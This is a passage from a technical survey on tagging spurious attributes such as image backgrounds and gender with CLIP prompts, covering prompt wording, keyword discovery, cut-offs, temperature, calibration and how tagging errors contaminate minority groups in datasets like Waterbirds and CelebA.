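The simplest prompt for each attribute value is its name alone. Ghosal and Li call their values "water" and "land", and "male" and "female". "Male" and "female" describe a portrait adequately, but few people would caption a photograph of a bird in a wood with the word "land". The land backgrounds in Waterbirds are all forest, so Setlur and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both wrote "forest". That prompt would not suit a collection of birds on lawns and streets. An image that fits neither prompt still gets one of the two tags, based on a weak, accidental resemblance.

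An attribute value that covers several kinds of scene needs several names. An and colleagues also tried a longer list of backgrounds, which adds "in forest", "in sky", "on street", "on grass", "on tree", "on beach", "on a branch", "with flowers" and "with human". They were classifying birds, so it didn't matter that "in sky" and "with human" belong to neither land nor water. A tagger has to assign every name to land or water, including names that fit badly, such as "on beach", since a beach has both sand and sea. Kim and colleagues count it as water, which is reasonable in Waterbirds because none of the land backgrounds are beaches.

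Some of the other names, such as "surfer", "boat" and "dock", refer to things found near water rather than to the water itself. They can help with ocean pictures that contain those things. But another dataset might show a boat in a driveway, and "boat" would then produce wrong tags.

### The sentence around the name

CLIP learned from captions, so a phrase that reads like a caption is a safer prompt than a single word. "Water" alone also fits a picture of a drinking glass, but "Bird in front of water" makes clear that the water is the background. The prompt for the other background has the same form, so the extra words favor neither one.

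The choice of preposition can change what a prompt describes. "A bird on water" suggests a swimming bird, but many of the landbirds in Waterbirds are woodland birds pasted over a lake. "In front of water" fits any bird with water behind it, which is what the benchmark's background label records. This difference may help explain why Setlur and colleagues achieved higher tagging accuracy.

Instead of looking for the one best sentence, a user can average many. OpenAI did this for ImageNet with 80 templates, such as "a bad photo of a {class}" and "a sculpture of a {class}". To tag an image, one computes the text vectors $w_{a,1},\dots,w_{a,M}$ of the $M$ prompts for attribute value $a$, averages them and rescales the result to length 1:

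$$\bar w_a=\frac{\sum_m w_{a,m}}{\left\|\sum_m w_{a,m}\right\|}$$

Kim and colleagues combine OpenAI's general templates with seven of their own: the bare name, "bird on [name]", "bird on a [name]", "bird and a [name]", and the same three with "fowl" in place of "bird". Four names for land and seven for water give 28 and 49 combinations, so if they used all 80 general templates, land had 2,240 prompts and water had 3,920. Many of the prompts are ungrammatical, but each has little influence on the average. Zhao and colleagues also vary their template, using "a painting of", "a close-up photo of" and "a photo of a small" to allow for differences in style and resolution.

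Averaging makes the tags less dependent on any one wording, but it also has a side effect. The similarity between an image and the averaged vector is

$$\cos(x,\bar w_a)=\frac{1}{\ell_a}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \cos(x,w_{a,m}),\qquad \ell_a=\left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_m w_{a,m}\right\|$$

The length $\ell_a$ is 1 if all the prompts have the same vector, and it shrinks as they become more varied. A value with more varied prompts therefore gets higher similarities to every image, as long as the average similarity is positive. For example, if two prompts have vectors with a cosine of 0.8, $\ell_a$ is 0.949, and an average similarity of 0.25 becomes 0.264. Kim and colleagues' names for water range from "surfer" to "lake", while their names for land are four words for trees, so their average probably favors water slightly. A different cut-off can correct for this.

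Measurements by An and colleagues suggest that a prompt's wording can have a large effect on its similarity to an image. They turned ImageNet photographs upside down, inverted the colors and compared the results with several descriptions. Similarity was 0.254 for a prompt that named only the class and 0.303 when the prompts also described the changes correctly. Replacing the description with random characters gave 0.282, which was higher than the 0.263 for a wrong description. Part of the reason may be that they averaged three prompts for each kind of description, and three prompts with different random strings have more varied vectors than three ordinary sentences. Whatever the cause, a similarity score is informative only when compared with the score for a prompt of the same form.

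### Finding names in a classifier's mistakes

B2T is meant for users who don't know which words to use, or don't know which attribute is spurious. It needs class labels but no group labels. The steps are as follows:

1. Train an ordinary ERM classifier and collect the validation images of one class that it gets wrong.
2. Generate a caption for each of these images with a captioning model. Kim and colleagues use ClipCap.
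3. Extract up to 20 keywords of one to three words from the captions, using a standard algorithm called YAKE.
4. Keep the keywords that are more similar to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones.

The last step relies on a score. For a keyword $a$ and the images $D$ of one class,

$$s(a;D)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\text{sim}(a,D)$ is the average cosine similarity between the keyword's vector and the vectors of the images in $D$. A word such as "bird" fits both sets equally well and scores close to zero. "Forest" scores high for waterbirds because the waterbirds that the classifier gets wrong are mostly on land. For tagging, Kim and colleagues keep keywords that score above 1.0. A difference between two cosines can't exceed 2, so the published scores, which go up to 3.61, must be on an enlarged scale, presumably multiplied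 by 100.

| Class of the images | Keywords and scores |
|---|---|
| Waterbird | bamboo forest 3.61, bamboo 2.85, forest 2.27, woods 2.24, bird −0.09, pond −0.27 |
| Landbird | seagull 3.10, beach 2.45, water 1.51, lake 1.25 |
| Blond | man 1.06, player 0.35, face −0.28, actress −1.63 |

A high-scoring keyword names the attribute value of the minority group. Misclassified waterbirds supply the keywords for land backgrounds, and misclassified landbirds supply those for water.

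Choosing keywords by score still requires judgment. "Seagull" has the highest score among landbirds, but it names a waterbird, not a background. It probably scores high because CLIP associates gulls with the sea. Kim and colleagues left it out of their tagging prompts. They also left out "bamboo forest", the highest-scoring keyword of all, and used the broader "forest" and "woods".

Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images similar to that keyword, but this is weak evidence that the score works. They measure accuracy by how well similarity to the keyword separates correctly classified from misclassified images, and the score is the difference in average similarity between the same two sets, so a strong correlation is almost guaranteed. Better evidence comes from changing the models. Five captioning models all produced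 "man", "forest", "bamboo" and "beach", although "rainforest" and "lake" came only from ClipCap. Four scoring models ranked the keywords similarly, but the threshold of 1.0 doesn't carry over between them. "Player" scores 0.35 with CLIP, 1.30 with OpenCLIP (a version trained on public data) and 2.67 with BLIP-2, another image-text model.

The classifier may make few errors. Based on the accuracy Kim and colleagues report, theirs misclassified about 35 of the 266 waterbirds in the validation set, which is balanced across backgrounds. In data with the training set's proportions, only about 13 of 266 waterbirds would be on land, so the keywords would have to come from a handful of captions.

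Like Just Train Twice, B2T assumes that a classifier's mistakes indicate the minority groups. But it uses the mistakes only to find words. A person can check these before tagging anything, so a few unrelated errors do less harm. On MetaShift it found "street" and "parked" for cats, and "room" and "sleeping" for dogs. It can also suggest attributes nobody had thought of. In ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found that ants in pictures described with the word "flower" tend to be mistaken for bees. They warn that captioning models may give uninformative descriptions of medical and satellite images, where finding the right words is also hardest for a user.

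### Finding names with GPT-4

Zhao and colleagues skip the classifier. They caption every training image with a model called BLIP, merge the captions of each class into one text and have GPT-4 extract "a list of predominant keywords" from it. The instruction doesn't mention classes, bias or backgrounds. To select the keywords specific to a class, they then compute a score with CLIP:

$$s(w,c)=\text{sim}(w,D_c)-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}\text{sim}(w,D_{c'})$$

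Here $D_c$ contains the training images of class $c$, and $C$ is the number of classes. A keyword scores high if it fits the images of its own class better than those of the other classes. On Waterbirds and CelebA, Zhao and colleagues keep the five highest-scoring keywords for each class. These keywords therefore describe the usual background of each class, whereas B2T's keywords describe the unusual one.

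Much of the benefit seems to come from the score. Without it, the keywords were "biological species", "bird" and "beach" for waterbirds, and "biological species", "bird" and "tree" for landbirds. Zhao and colleagues expected a language model to extract better keywords than YAKE, and point out that B2T's lists included "dog" for Waterbirds and "person" for CelebA. But they didn't run YAKE's keywords through their own score, so we can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the score.

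Comparing classes can produce keywords that describe the class itself, since that is what distinguishes the classes best. The keywords for blond people include "blonde hair", and those for waterbirds include "seagull". A tagger that relied on such words would partly repeat the class label instead of detecting the attribute. B2T is less prone to this problem because it compares images within one class.

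The instruction to the language model can also exclude class words. For EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, An and colleagues gave 200 captions of similar images and the list of classes to GPT-4, and specified that the attributes must not overlap with the classes. GPT-4 suggested the source of the image, such as NASA or Google Maps, which is a plausible spurious attribute. It also suggested hurricanes and earthquakes. An and colleagues concede that the suggestions are not always appropriate.

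### Attributes without a natural opposite

Prompts can contrast forest with water, but many attributes, such as a drain in a chest X-ray, are either present or absent. People mention a drain or snow in a caption, but they rarely mention that there is none. An and colleagues give the example of an upright photograph, which most people would caption without saying that it is upright. A prompt for the absence of an attribute therefore has little to match in CLIP's training data.

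Negation is not a good solution, because a prompt like "a chest X-ray without a drain" could easily match images that do show a drain. The prompt still contains the word "drain", and An and colleagues suspect that CLIP treats a text largely as an unordered collection of words.

Another option is a positive word for the ordinary state. An and colleagues altered half of the ImageNet test images in one of 13 ways and had CLIP decide which images were altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used "clear" as the opposite of snow, frost, fog, noise and blur, and "normal" as the opposite of distorted or inverted. Accuracy was between 78% and 94% for the three kinds of weather but only between 59% and 67% for noise and blur, even though "clear" was the opposite for all five. Accuracy was lowest for "bright" against "dark", at 57% to 59%. Brightness may be hard for CLIP to judge,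 but "dark" was also a questionable opposite, because the unaltered images had ordinary lighting and almost none were dark.

Kim and colleagues' keywords for CelebA create the same difficulty. They look for keywords only in misclassified images of blond people, which yield "man" but no contrasting keyword. Their tagging prompts therefore contrast "man" and "male" with an empty string. With their second template, this means comparing "man celebrity" with "celebrity". Since "celebrity" describes every image in the dataset, the tag depends on whether adding "man" makes the match better or worse. Adding it should improve the match for men and worsen it for women, but it also changes the length and form of the prompt, which can shift the similarity of all images at once. If that happens, a similarity difference of zero is no longer a natural dividing line between the two groups.

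Gender is easy to write prompts for, because "man" and "woman" fit the same wording. A drain or a watermark may have no such alternative, in which case a general prompt such as "a chest X-ray" is a reasonable counterpart to "a chest X-ray with a drainage tube". The user will probably need to adjust the cut-off.

### Whether to name the class

The class of each training image is known, so the prompt could say "waterbird" instead of "bird". But a class word can also describe the background. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that, in CLIP's embedding space, images of landbirds on water are closer on average to the prompt for waterbirds than images of waterbirds on land are. This suggests that CLIP associates the word "waterbird" as much with the scene as with the bird.

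Class names in the prompts can bias tags toward each class's usual background. Suppose a tagger compares an image of a waterbird in a forest with the prompts "a waterbird on water" and "a landbird in a forest". The background matches the second prompt, but the bird's webbed feet and bill match the first. If the bird is large and the forest indistinct, the tagger labels the image "water". These errors occur in the minority groups, where correct tags matter most.

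The remedy is to compare only prompts that name the image's own class, such as "a waterbird on water" and "a waterbird in a forest". If the vector of a prompt were the sum of a class part $u_y$ and an attribute part $v_a$, the class part would cancel:

$$\hat x\cdot(u_y+v_1)-\hat x\cdot(u_y+v_2)=\hat x\cdot(v_1-v_2)$$

A real text encoder doesn't add words up so neatly, and the final rescaling to length 1 also changes the sum. The class word may also outweigh the rest of the prompt. An and colleagues cite a finding that GLIP, a model similar to CLIP, often disregards context in a prompt and relies heavily on the class name. If the class word dominates in this way, the two prompts will have almost the same vector, and small accidental differences will decide the tag.

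Zhao et al. include the class in every prompt and assign each image to the group whose prompts fit best. They don't make clear whether they compare each image only with prompts for its own class. Setlur et al. and Jiang et al. avoid this question by writing "bird" instead of the class name. The class word then can't influence the assignment, but the bird in the picture still can. In Setlur et al.'s theoretical model, a duck makes an image look slightly more like water under any prompt.

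An and colleagues measured the effect of class words on attribute recognition with the 13 image alterations. One version of their method puts each ImageNet class into the prompt in turn and adds up the results:

$$p(z\mid x)=\frac{\sum_y \exp(S_{y,z})}{\sum_{z'}\sum_y \exp(S_{y,z'})}$$

Here $z$ is the attribute value, $y$ runs over the classes, and $S_{y,z}$ is the similarity between image $x$ and a prompt that names both. The other version uses "a photo of an object" and leaves the class out. Average accuracy was 74.3% with class words and 73.8% without, but results differed widely between alterations.

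| Alteration | With class words | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Solarized (some tones reversed) | 74.7 | 88.8 |
| Fog | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| Snow | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Grayscale | 84.7 | 74.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 72.0 | 60.0 |
| Average of all 13 | 74.3 | 73.8 |

Class words helped with five alterations, hurt with seven and made no difference with one. Including them can therefore matter a great deal for a particular attribute, but there is no general rule about whether it helps or hurts. The experiment also can't show the pull toward the usual background, because An and colleagues altered images of all classes alike, so no class had a usual value of the attribute. They also summed over every class, whereas a tagger for training data can use each image's correct class. Until someone tests class words on data where class and attribute are correlated, a neutral noun such as "bird" is the more cautious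 choice.

### Tests that change only the wording

There are few controlled tests of how prompt wording affects tagging. Such a test would keep the model, images and cut-off fixed, change one part of the prompt, and count the correct tags in each group. An and colleagues made a similar comparison, but for artificial alterations rather than backgrounds or gender. They also report that replacing a word with a synonym sometimes has a noticeable effect, and that using several descriptions reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

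Most other evidence is about how well a model recognizes the class. Kim and colleagues, for example, added keywords to CLIP's class prompts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 50.3% to 61.7% with high-scoring keywords and fell to 45.4% with low-scoring ones. This experiment did not involve tags.

Again for classifying birds, An and colleagues' longer list of backgrounds worked better than "on land" and "on water" with one CLIP model and worse with another. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 44.6% without any background in the prompt, 44.9% with "on land" and "on water", and 61.1% with the longer list. With the smaller ViT-B/32, the three figures were 47.3%, 66.1% and 60.3%. These tests used the Waterbirds training set, where the smallest group has only 56 images.

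Class accuracy is a poor measure of tagging accuracy. When An and colleagues added a true description of how the images had been altered to the class prompts, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.16 percentage points on average. Adding the description that CLIP had inferred raised it by 1.17 points, even though CLIP was wrong about a quarter of the time in their test of attribute recognition. A wording could therefore produce many wrong tags without visibly affecting class accuracy.

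Users can easily test wordings on their own data, because the image vectors stay the same and each new prompt takes only one pass through the text encoder. Even without attribute labels, comparing two pairs of prompts gives a minimum for their combined error rate. If an attribute has two values and the two pairs disagree on 10% of the images, exactly one pair is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. It is best to compute this separately for each class, because disagreement about a few hundred waterbirds would barely change the overall rate in a dataset with thousands of landbirds. Agreement is weaker evidence that the prompts are right, since similar wordings may fail on the same images.

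## Turning similarities into tags: cut-off and temperature

With two prompts, a single number decides the tag. The similarity margin is the image's similarity to one prompt minus its similarity to the other. For the backgrounds in Waterbirds,

$$m(x)=\cos(x,w_{\text{water}})-\cos(x,w_{\text{land}})$$

Picking the nearer prompt tags an image "water" if $m(x)$ is positive and "land" if it is negative, so the cut-off is zero. OpenAI's paper on CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes the zero-shot classifier as a logistic regression with "no bias", meaning it has no constant to shift the cut-off. An ordinary classifier would learn that constant from labeled examples. Zero is only a default and may not separate the two backgrounds well.

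### Why zero may be the wrong cut

One prompt may be closer to all images, whatever they show. An image with similarities of 0.26 and 0.24 has a margin of only 0.02, so a small constant offset can affect how images are tagged. In the earlier example, averaging varied prompts added 0.014 to a similarity. If only the water prompt gained this much, land images with margins just below zero would be tagged "water".

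The attribute values may also be unequally common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 waterbirds are on land. Their margins follow a bell curve centered on −0.02, those of the other 950 follow one centered on 0.02, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.015. The cut that gives the fewest wrong tags is

$$t=\frac{\mu_{w}+\mu_{l}}{2}+\frac{s^2}{\mu_{w}-\mu_{l}}\,\ln\frac{\pi_{l}}{\pi_{w}}$$

where $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ are the two centers, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the shares of water and land. With equal shares the logarithm is zero and the cut lies halfway between the centers. With 5% on land it moves to −0.017, because land is so rare among waterbirds that a slightly negative margin is more likely to come from a water picture.

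| Cut | Land images tagged "land" (of 50) | Water images tagged "land" (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 87 |
| −0.012 (tags 5% as land) | 35 | 15 |
| −0.017 (fewest wrong tags) | 30 | 7 |

A cut-off of zero gives the best worst-group tagging accuracy in this example, about 91% for both backgrounds. But two thirds of the images it tags as waterbirds on land are on water. The cut-off with the fewest errors avoids this but misses 20 of the 50 images that robust training most needs. The best cut-off therefore depends on whether missing minority images or wrongly including others harms training more.

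### Other ways to set the cut

If the user knows what share of the images has the attribute, they can sort the images by margin and tag that share from one end. A constant offset has no effect because it doesn't change the order. This rule also produces as many false positives as false negatives, because for each land image it misses, it tags a water image instead. But the share is hard to estimate accurately. If a random sample of 200 waterbirds gives an estimate of 5% on land, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true share could easily be 3% or 7%.

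The class labels are known, so each class can have its own cut at no extra labeling cost. Results from Ghosal and Li suggest that this would be useful. Cutting at zero, they correctly tagged 83.9% of waterbirds on land, 98.3% of waterbirds on water, 88.6% of landbirds on water and 97.3% of landbirds on land. These percentages fit the group sizes in the training set, so we can turn them back into counts:

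| Minority group | True size | Images tagged as this group | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 65 | 47 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 257 | 163 |

Both minority groups come out too large. Correcting their sizes would require fewer "land" tags among waterbirds and fewer "water" tags among landbirds, and no single cut-off can do both. CLIP tagged 1,305 images as water, but only 1,241 have water backgrounds, so matching the overall share would require raising the cut-off, which would tag even more waterbirds as "land".

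With a small hand-labeled sample, the user can choose the cut-off that does best on the measure that matters most, and an ROC curve shows the trade-off at every possible cut-off. A random sample is inefficient because only about five of 100 waterbirds would be on land. Sorting each class by margin and labeling images from the minority end works better. With Ghosal and Li's tags, someone who checked the 65 waterbirds tagged "land" would remove all 18 wrong tags and keep 47 of the 56 waterbirds that are actually on land. Also checking the 257 landbirds tagged "water" would make 322 images in total, or 7% of the training set. Checking images slightly past a margin of zero would probably recover some of the missed ones too.

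Ghosal and Li, Jiang and colleagues, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues all tag each image by its nearest prompt, and none of them compares a cut-off of zero with any other. Yang and colleagues tested the closest alternative, fitting a mixture of two bell curves to their scores, which adapts to both an offset and unequal shares, but their scores come from example images rather than text.

There is also indirect evidence from predicting the class. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tried mean-centering, which subtracts the average vector from every image vector. With two prompts, this amounts to cutting at the average margin instead of zero:

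$$(\hat x-\bar x)\cdot(w_1-w_2)=m(x)-\bar m$$

With CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, mean-centering raised worst-group class accuracy from 31.9% to 53.7% but lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 75.9%. Zero was evidently a poor cut-off for the worst group. The average margin is also a doubtful cut-off because it tends to split the images too evenly, when only 22% of the test images are waterbirds. It would have the same weakness for tagging backgrounds in the training set, where 26% of the images show water.

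### Leaving uncertain images untagged

Another option is to tag only the images whose margin is far enough from zero and leave the rest out of training. This removes many wrong tags, but the discarded images can come mainly from the minority groups.

The tagger in Nam and colleagues' Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) had this problem because it learns partly from its own confident tags. Images from large groups reach the confidence threshold of 0.95 sooner and then dominate the training. In a run on CelebA with 5% of the validation labels, blond men were 0.83% of the unlabeled images but only 0.68% of those above the threshold. The tagger also confidently tagged 15,344 images as blond women in a set that contained only 15,240, so it must have mistaken some men for women.

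SSA therefore uses adaptive thresholds. The smallest group keeps the threshold of 0.95, and every other group gets a threshold that stops it from contributing more images than the smallest one:

$$|L_g|+|U_g(\tau_g)|\;\le\;|L_{\min}|+|U_{\min}(0.95)|$$

Here $L_g$ contains the labeled training images in group $g$, and $U_g(\tau_g)$ contains the unlabeled images that the tagger assigns to $g$ with a confidence of at least $\tau_g$. The subscript "min" marks the smallest group. SSA recalculates the thresholds throughout training. In the CelebA run, each group contributed between 501 and 716 images, compared with between 712 and 45,897 under a fixed threshold.

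Tagging accuracy for blond men rose from 67.8% to 75.7% with 5% of the validation labels, and from 76.4% to 83.6% with 10%. For non-blond women, it fell from 92.2% to 83.3% with 5% and from 94.2% to 89.5% with 10%. With more than 70,000 non-blond women, a nine-point drop means thousands of extra wrong tags. But because the class label is known, these images move into the equally large group of non-blond men and can't end up in the small group of blond men.

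Adaptive thresholds don't transfer directly to CLIP because they determine which images the tagger learns from, and CLIP doesn't learn from its own tags. After training, SSA's tagger gives every image the more probable tag without any threshold, because Nam and colleagues want to use the whole training set. Applying adaptive thresholds to the final tags would shrink every group to the size of the smallest, which would discard about 95% of the images in Waterbirds.

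The idea could still help someone who uses CLIP's tags to train a second tagger, such as a linear classifier on the image vectors. They could take the same number of images from each tagged group, starting with those whose margins are furthest from zero. This appears to be untested. The 0.95 threshold would also need replacing, because CLIP's confidence depends on the temperature.

### Temperature

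A soft tag gives each attribute value a probability. With two prompts, the softmax formula reduces to a function of the margin:

$$p(\text{water}\mid x)= \frac{1}{1+e^{-m(x)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ doesn't affect hard tags but can change soft tags a lot. For an image with similarities of 0.26 to the water prompt and 0.24 to the land prompt, the probability of water is 50.5% at a temperature of 1 and 88.1% at 1/100.

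| Margin | $\tau=30$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=1/30$ | $\tau=1/100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 50.0% | 50.1% | 53.7% | 62.2% |
| 0.02 | 50.0% | 50.5% | 64.6% | 88.1% |
| 0.05 | 50.0% | 51.2% | 81.8% | 99.3% |

CLIP learned its temperature in pretraining. OpenAI started it at 0.07 and kept it from falling below 0.01, because lower values made training unstable. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports a final value of 0.01, so the temperature would probably have fallen further without the limit. Pretraining was also a different task, matching each image to one of 32,768 captions. There is no strong reason to expect the same temperature to give the right probabilities for a choice between two backgrounds.

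The low temperature helps explain why the margins are so small. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) compared models trained at fixed temperatures of 0.07 and 0.01, and found smaller margins between matching and non-matching pairs at 0.01. The loss divides every similarity by the temperature, so at 0.01 a gap of a few hundredths becomes a large one.

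The learned temperature varies between models. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) lists final temperatures from 1/57 to 1/92 across 60 combinations of image encoder, text encoder and training set. With two candidate tags, a similarity margin of 0.02 would give the higher-scoring tag a probability of 76% at 1/57 and 86% at 1/92. A user who wants soft tags should therefore start from their own model's temperature.

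Two of the main papers on tagging leave the temperature unclear. Jiang and colleagues write the formula with division by $\tau$ and set $\tau$ to 30, which would put every probability close to 50%. They almost certainly multiplied by 30, which is a temperature of 1/30. Their training method gives more weight to groups in which the correct class gets a low probability, and a setting called $\eta$ controls how much more. If all probabilities were near 50%, $\eta$ would hardly matter, but they found that values between 5 and 10 worked well and that very large ones could do harm. The paper doesn't link to code that would settle the question. The temperature doesn't affect their tags, which depend only on the nearest prompt.

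The temperature does affect Ghosal and Li's tags, because their main method trains on soft tags. They give the softmax formula with a temperature $T$ but state no value, even in their tables of settings, so it would have to come from the code repository named in the paper. The value can't have been near 1, because every image would then belong about equally to both groups of its class, and the soft tags would contain almost no information about the background. That would be hard to reconcile with the 89.4% worst-group accuracy they report on Waterbirds.

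### Calibration

Soft tags are calibrated if their probabilities match how often they are right. Of the images that get an 80% probability of water, 80% should actually show water. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b\bigr|$$

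where $n_b$ of the $n$ images fall into bin $b$, and $\text{conf}_b$ and $\text{acc}_b$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin.

Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the calibration error of CLIP-style models in *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*. They fitted one temperature per model on ImageNet and reused it on three other datasets with different prompts. For a ViT-L/14 trained on 400 million image-text pairs, this reduced the average error from 6.7% to 1.4%. Fitting the temperature on labeled images from each dataset reduced it to 0.7%. The best temperatures in their plots are between about 1/74 and 1/65, so the standard 1/100 makes these models somewhat overconfident. At the fitted temperatures, a similarity margin of 0.02 between two prompts gives a confidence of 78% to 81% instead of 88%.

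*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) also found that a temperature fitted on half of the ImageNet validation images keeps zero-shot CLIP well calibrated on unusual test sets. This makes a temperature of around 1/70 a reasonable starting point for soft tags. But both studies tested class predictions, and calibrating tags for a spurious attribute is harder because the attribute is correlated with the class.

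Ghosal and Li's tags show the difficulty. By the counts above, a "land" tag was correct for 3,404 of 3,425 landbirds, or 99%, but for only 47 of 65 waterbirds, or 72%. The probability from the softmax depends only on the margin, so a landbird and a waterbird with the same margin get the same value. Changing the temperature can't fix this, since a margin of zero always means 50%. Calibrated tags need a separate offset $b_y$ for each class $y$:

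$$p(\text{water}\mid x,y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m(x)-b_y)/\tau}}$$

The user can fit $b_y$ and $\tau$ on a hand-labeled sample by maximizing the probability given to the correct labels. The offset $b_y$ is then the cut-off at which both attribute values are equally likely. Hard tags made with this cut-off have the fewest errors but may miss many minority images. Soft tags lose less of the minority group, because a waterbird with a 30% probability of land still counts partly as a waterbird on land.

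Testing calibration requires labeling new images from each class, sorting them into bins by predicted probability, and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share that has the attribute. Each class needs its own test because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the training set, so an error computed over all images could be close to zero even if their tags were badly wrong. Each bin also needs enough images, since with 50 images and a true share of 80%, the standard error is still about six percentage points.

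A rougher check needs no labels if the share of the attribute in each class is known. In Waterbirds, the probabilities of land for all 1,113 waterbirds should add up to about 56, but at a temperature of 1 they would add up to roughly 550. A wrong total shows that some of the probabilities are wrong, though individual errors can also cancel out and leave the total correct.

### Correcting similarities with reference images

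Density-Aware Translation, or DAT, is the zero-shot classifier with reference images that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested on satellite images and X-rays. It corrects the similarities for the uneven spread of CLIP's image vectors. Common kinds of image lie closer to the average vector than rare kinds. Cosine similarity to a prompt doesn't account for this, so two images can be equally similar to a group's prompt even though only one looks like a typical member of the group.

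For an image vector $z$ and each group $g$, DAT finds the $k$ nearest vectors among the group's reference images (56 on Waterbirds) and computes

$$D_g(z)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \text{NN}_k(z)}\frac{d_k(z)}{d_k(o)},\qquad \tilde s_g(x)=\frac{s_g(x)}{(D_g(z)+\varepsilon)^{\lambda}}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbor, $s_g$ is the similarity to the group's prompt, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If the image is further from its neighbors than they are from theirs, $D_g$ is above 1 and the similarity falls. The prediction is the class with the highest corrected score, where the scores include an average for each class as well as one for each group.

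Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove that the corrected score approximates the ideal ranking of groups under certain conditions, including that $D_g$ closely follows the group's true density. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, DAT reaches a worst-group accuracy of 83.3%, compared with 53.7% for mean-centering.

This result is probably due mostly to the reference images. With $\lambda=10$, the setting for Waterbirds, a 1% increase in $D_g$ lowers a similarity of 0.25 to about 0.226. This drop exceeds the 0.02 margin in the earlier example, so small differences in density can outweigh the effect of the text prompts.

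DAT could in principle correct background tags too, but it would need reference images with known backgrounds. The version without attribute labels, DAT*, gets these references by tagging images with the nearest prompt, so it relies on the uncorrected cut at zero. It also needs enough tagged images, because the algorithm sets $D_g$ to infinity for any group with fewer references than required, which reduces that group's score to zero. The Waterbirds training set contains 56 waterbirds on land, so a strict cut could eliminate that group.

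Some wrong tags among the references may do little harm. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues corrupted up to 15% of the group assignments in the reference sets, worst-group accuracy with ViT-L/14 stayed between 80.4% and 83.7%. CLIP's own errors could be more damaging than this artificial noise, because they tend to involve images that look like the wrong group. DAT* scored lower than DAT on Waterbirds, but it also used a $\lambda$ of 1 instead of 10, so wrong tags may explain only part of the difference.

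## Checking the tags against true labels

Researchers can count a tagger's errors on benchmarks that have true group labels. The most complete count is for Ghosal and Li's tags on the Waterbirds training set. Their tags made both minority groups too large, and they don't name the CLIP model they used. The table also covers the majority groups and gives each tagged group's contamination, the share of its images that belong to other groups.

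| Group | Tagging accuracy | Images in the group | Tagged correctly | Wrongly added | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 97.3% | 3,498 | 3,404 | 21 | 0.6% |
| Landbird on water | 88.6% | 184 | 163 | 94 | 37% |
| Waterbird on land | 83.9% | 56 | 47 | 18 | 28% |
| Waterbird on water | 98.3% | 1,057 | 1,039 | 9 | 0.9% |

CLIP tagged 4,653 of the 4,795 images correctly (97.0%), but more than a quarter of the images in each tagged minority group don't belong there. This matters because robust training uses the groups as tagged. A wrong tag moves an image to the other group of its class. CLIP put nine waterbirds on land into the group for waterbirds on water, which has more than a thousand images. It made 18 errors in the other direction, adding them to a group with only 47 correct images.

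### Why rare groups suffer most

Within one class, let $\pi$ be the share of images in the minority group, $r$ the share of those that the tagger gets right (its recall), and $f$ the share of majority images that it gets wrong. The contamination of the tagged minority group is then

$$c=\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi r}$$

For waterbirds, $\pi$ is 5%, so there are 19 majority images for every minority image, and even a small $f$ puts many majority images in the tagged minority group. The table shows this for a tagger that has 90% recall and mistags 2% of majority images.

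| Minority share of the class | Contamination |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 1% | 69% |

If the minority group makes up 5% of the images, this tagger would have to tag about 99.5% of the majority images correctly to keep contamination below 10%. Contamination therefore depends more on the tagger's accuracy on the majority group than on its accuracy on the minority group.

A balanced test set understates how contaminated a tagged minority group is in training. The Waterbirds test set has 642 waterbirds on each background. At Ghosal and Li's error rates, the group tagged as waterbirds on land would contain about 539 correct images and 11 wrong ones, so 2% of it would be contaminated, compared with 28% in the training set. Anyone who measures a tagger on balanced data has to recompute contamination with the training set's proportions.

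Tagging errors contaminate groups more when there are several spurious attributes, because the number of groups multiplies. Sarridis and colleagues calculate the number of groups as the number of classes times the number of values of each attribute, which gives eight for UrbanCars. Suppose that a class has 10,000 images, that the background and the neighboring object each conflict with the class in 5% of them, independently, and that a tagger is right 97% of the time on each attribute. Only 25 images have both conflicts. The tagger would assign about 59 images to that group, and only 24 of them would belong there. The group would therefore be 60% contaminated, compared with 37% for a single attribute with the same error rate.

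### The bird influences the tag

CLIP is less accurate on minority images, and group size doesn't explain why. It mistook land backgrounds for water in 2.7% of images with landbirds and 16.1% of images with waterbirds. For water backgrounds, the error rate was 1.7% with waterbirds and 11.4% with landbirds.

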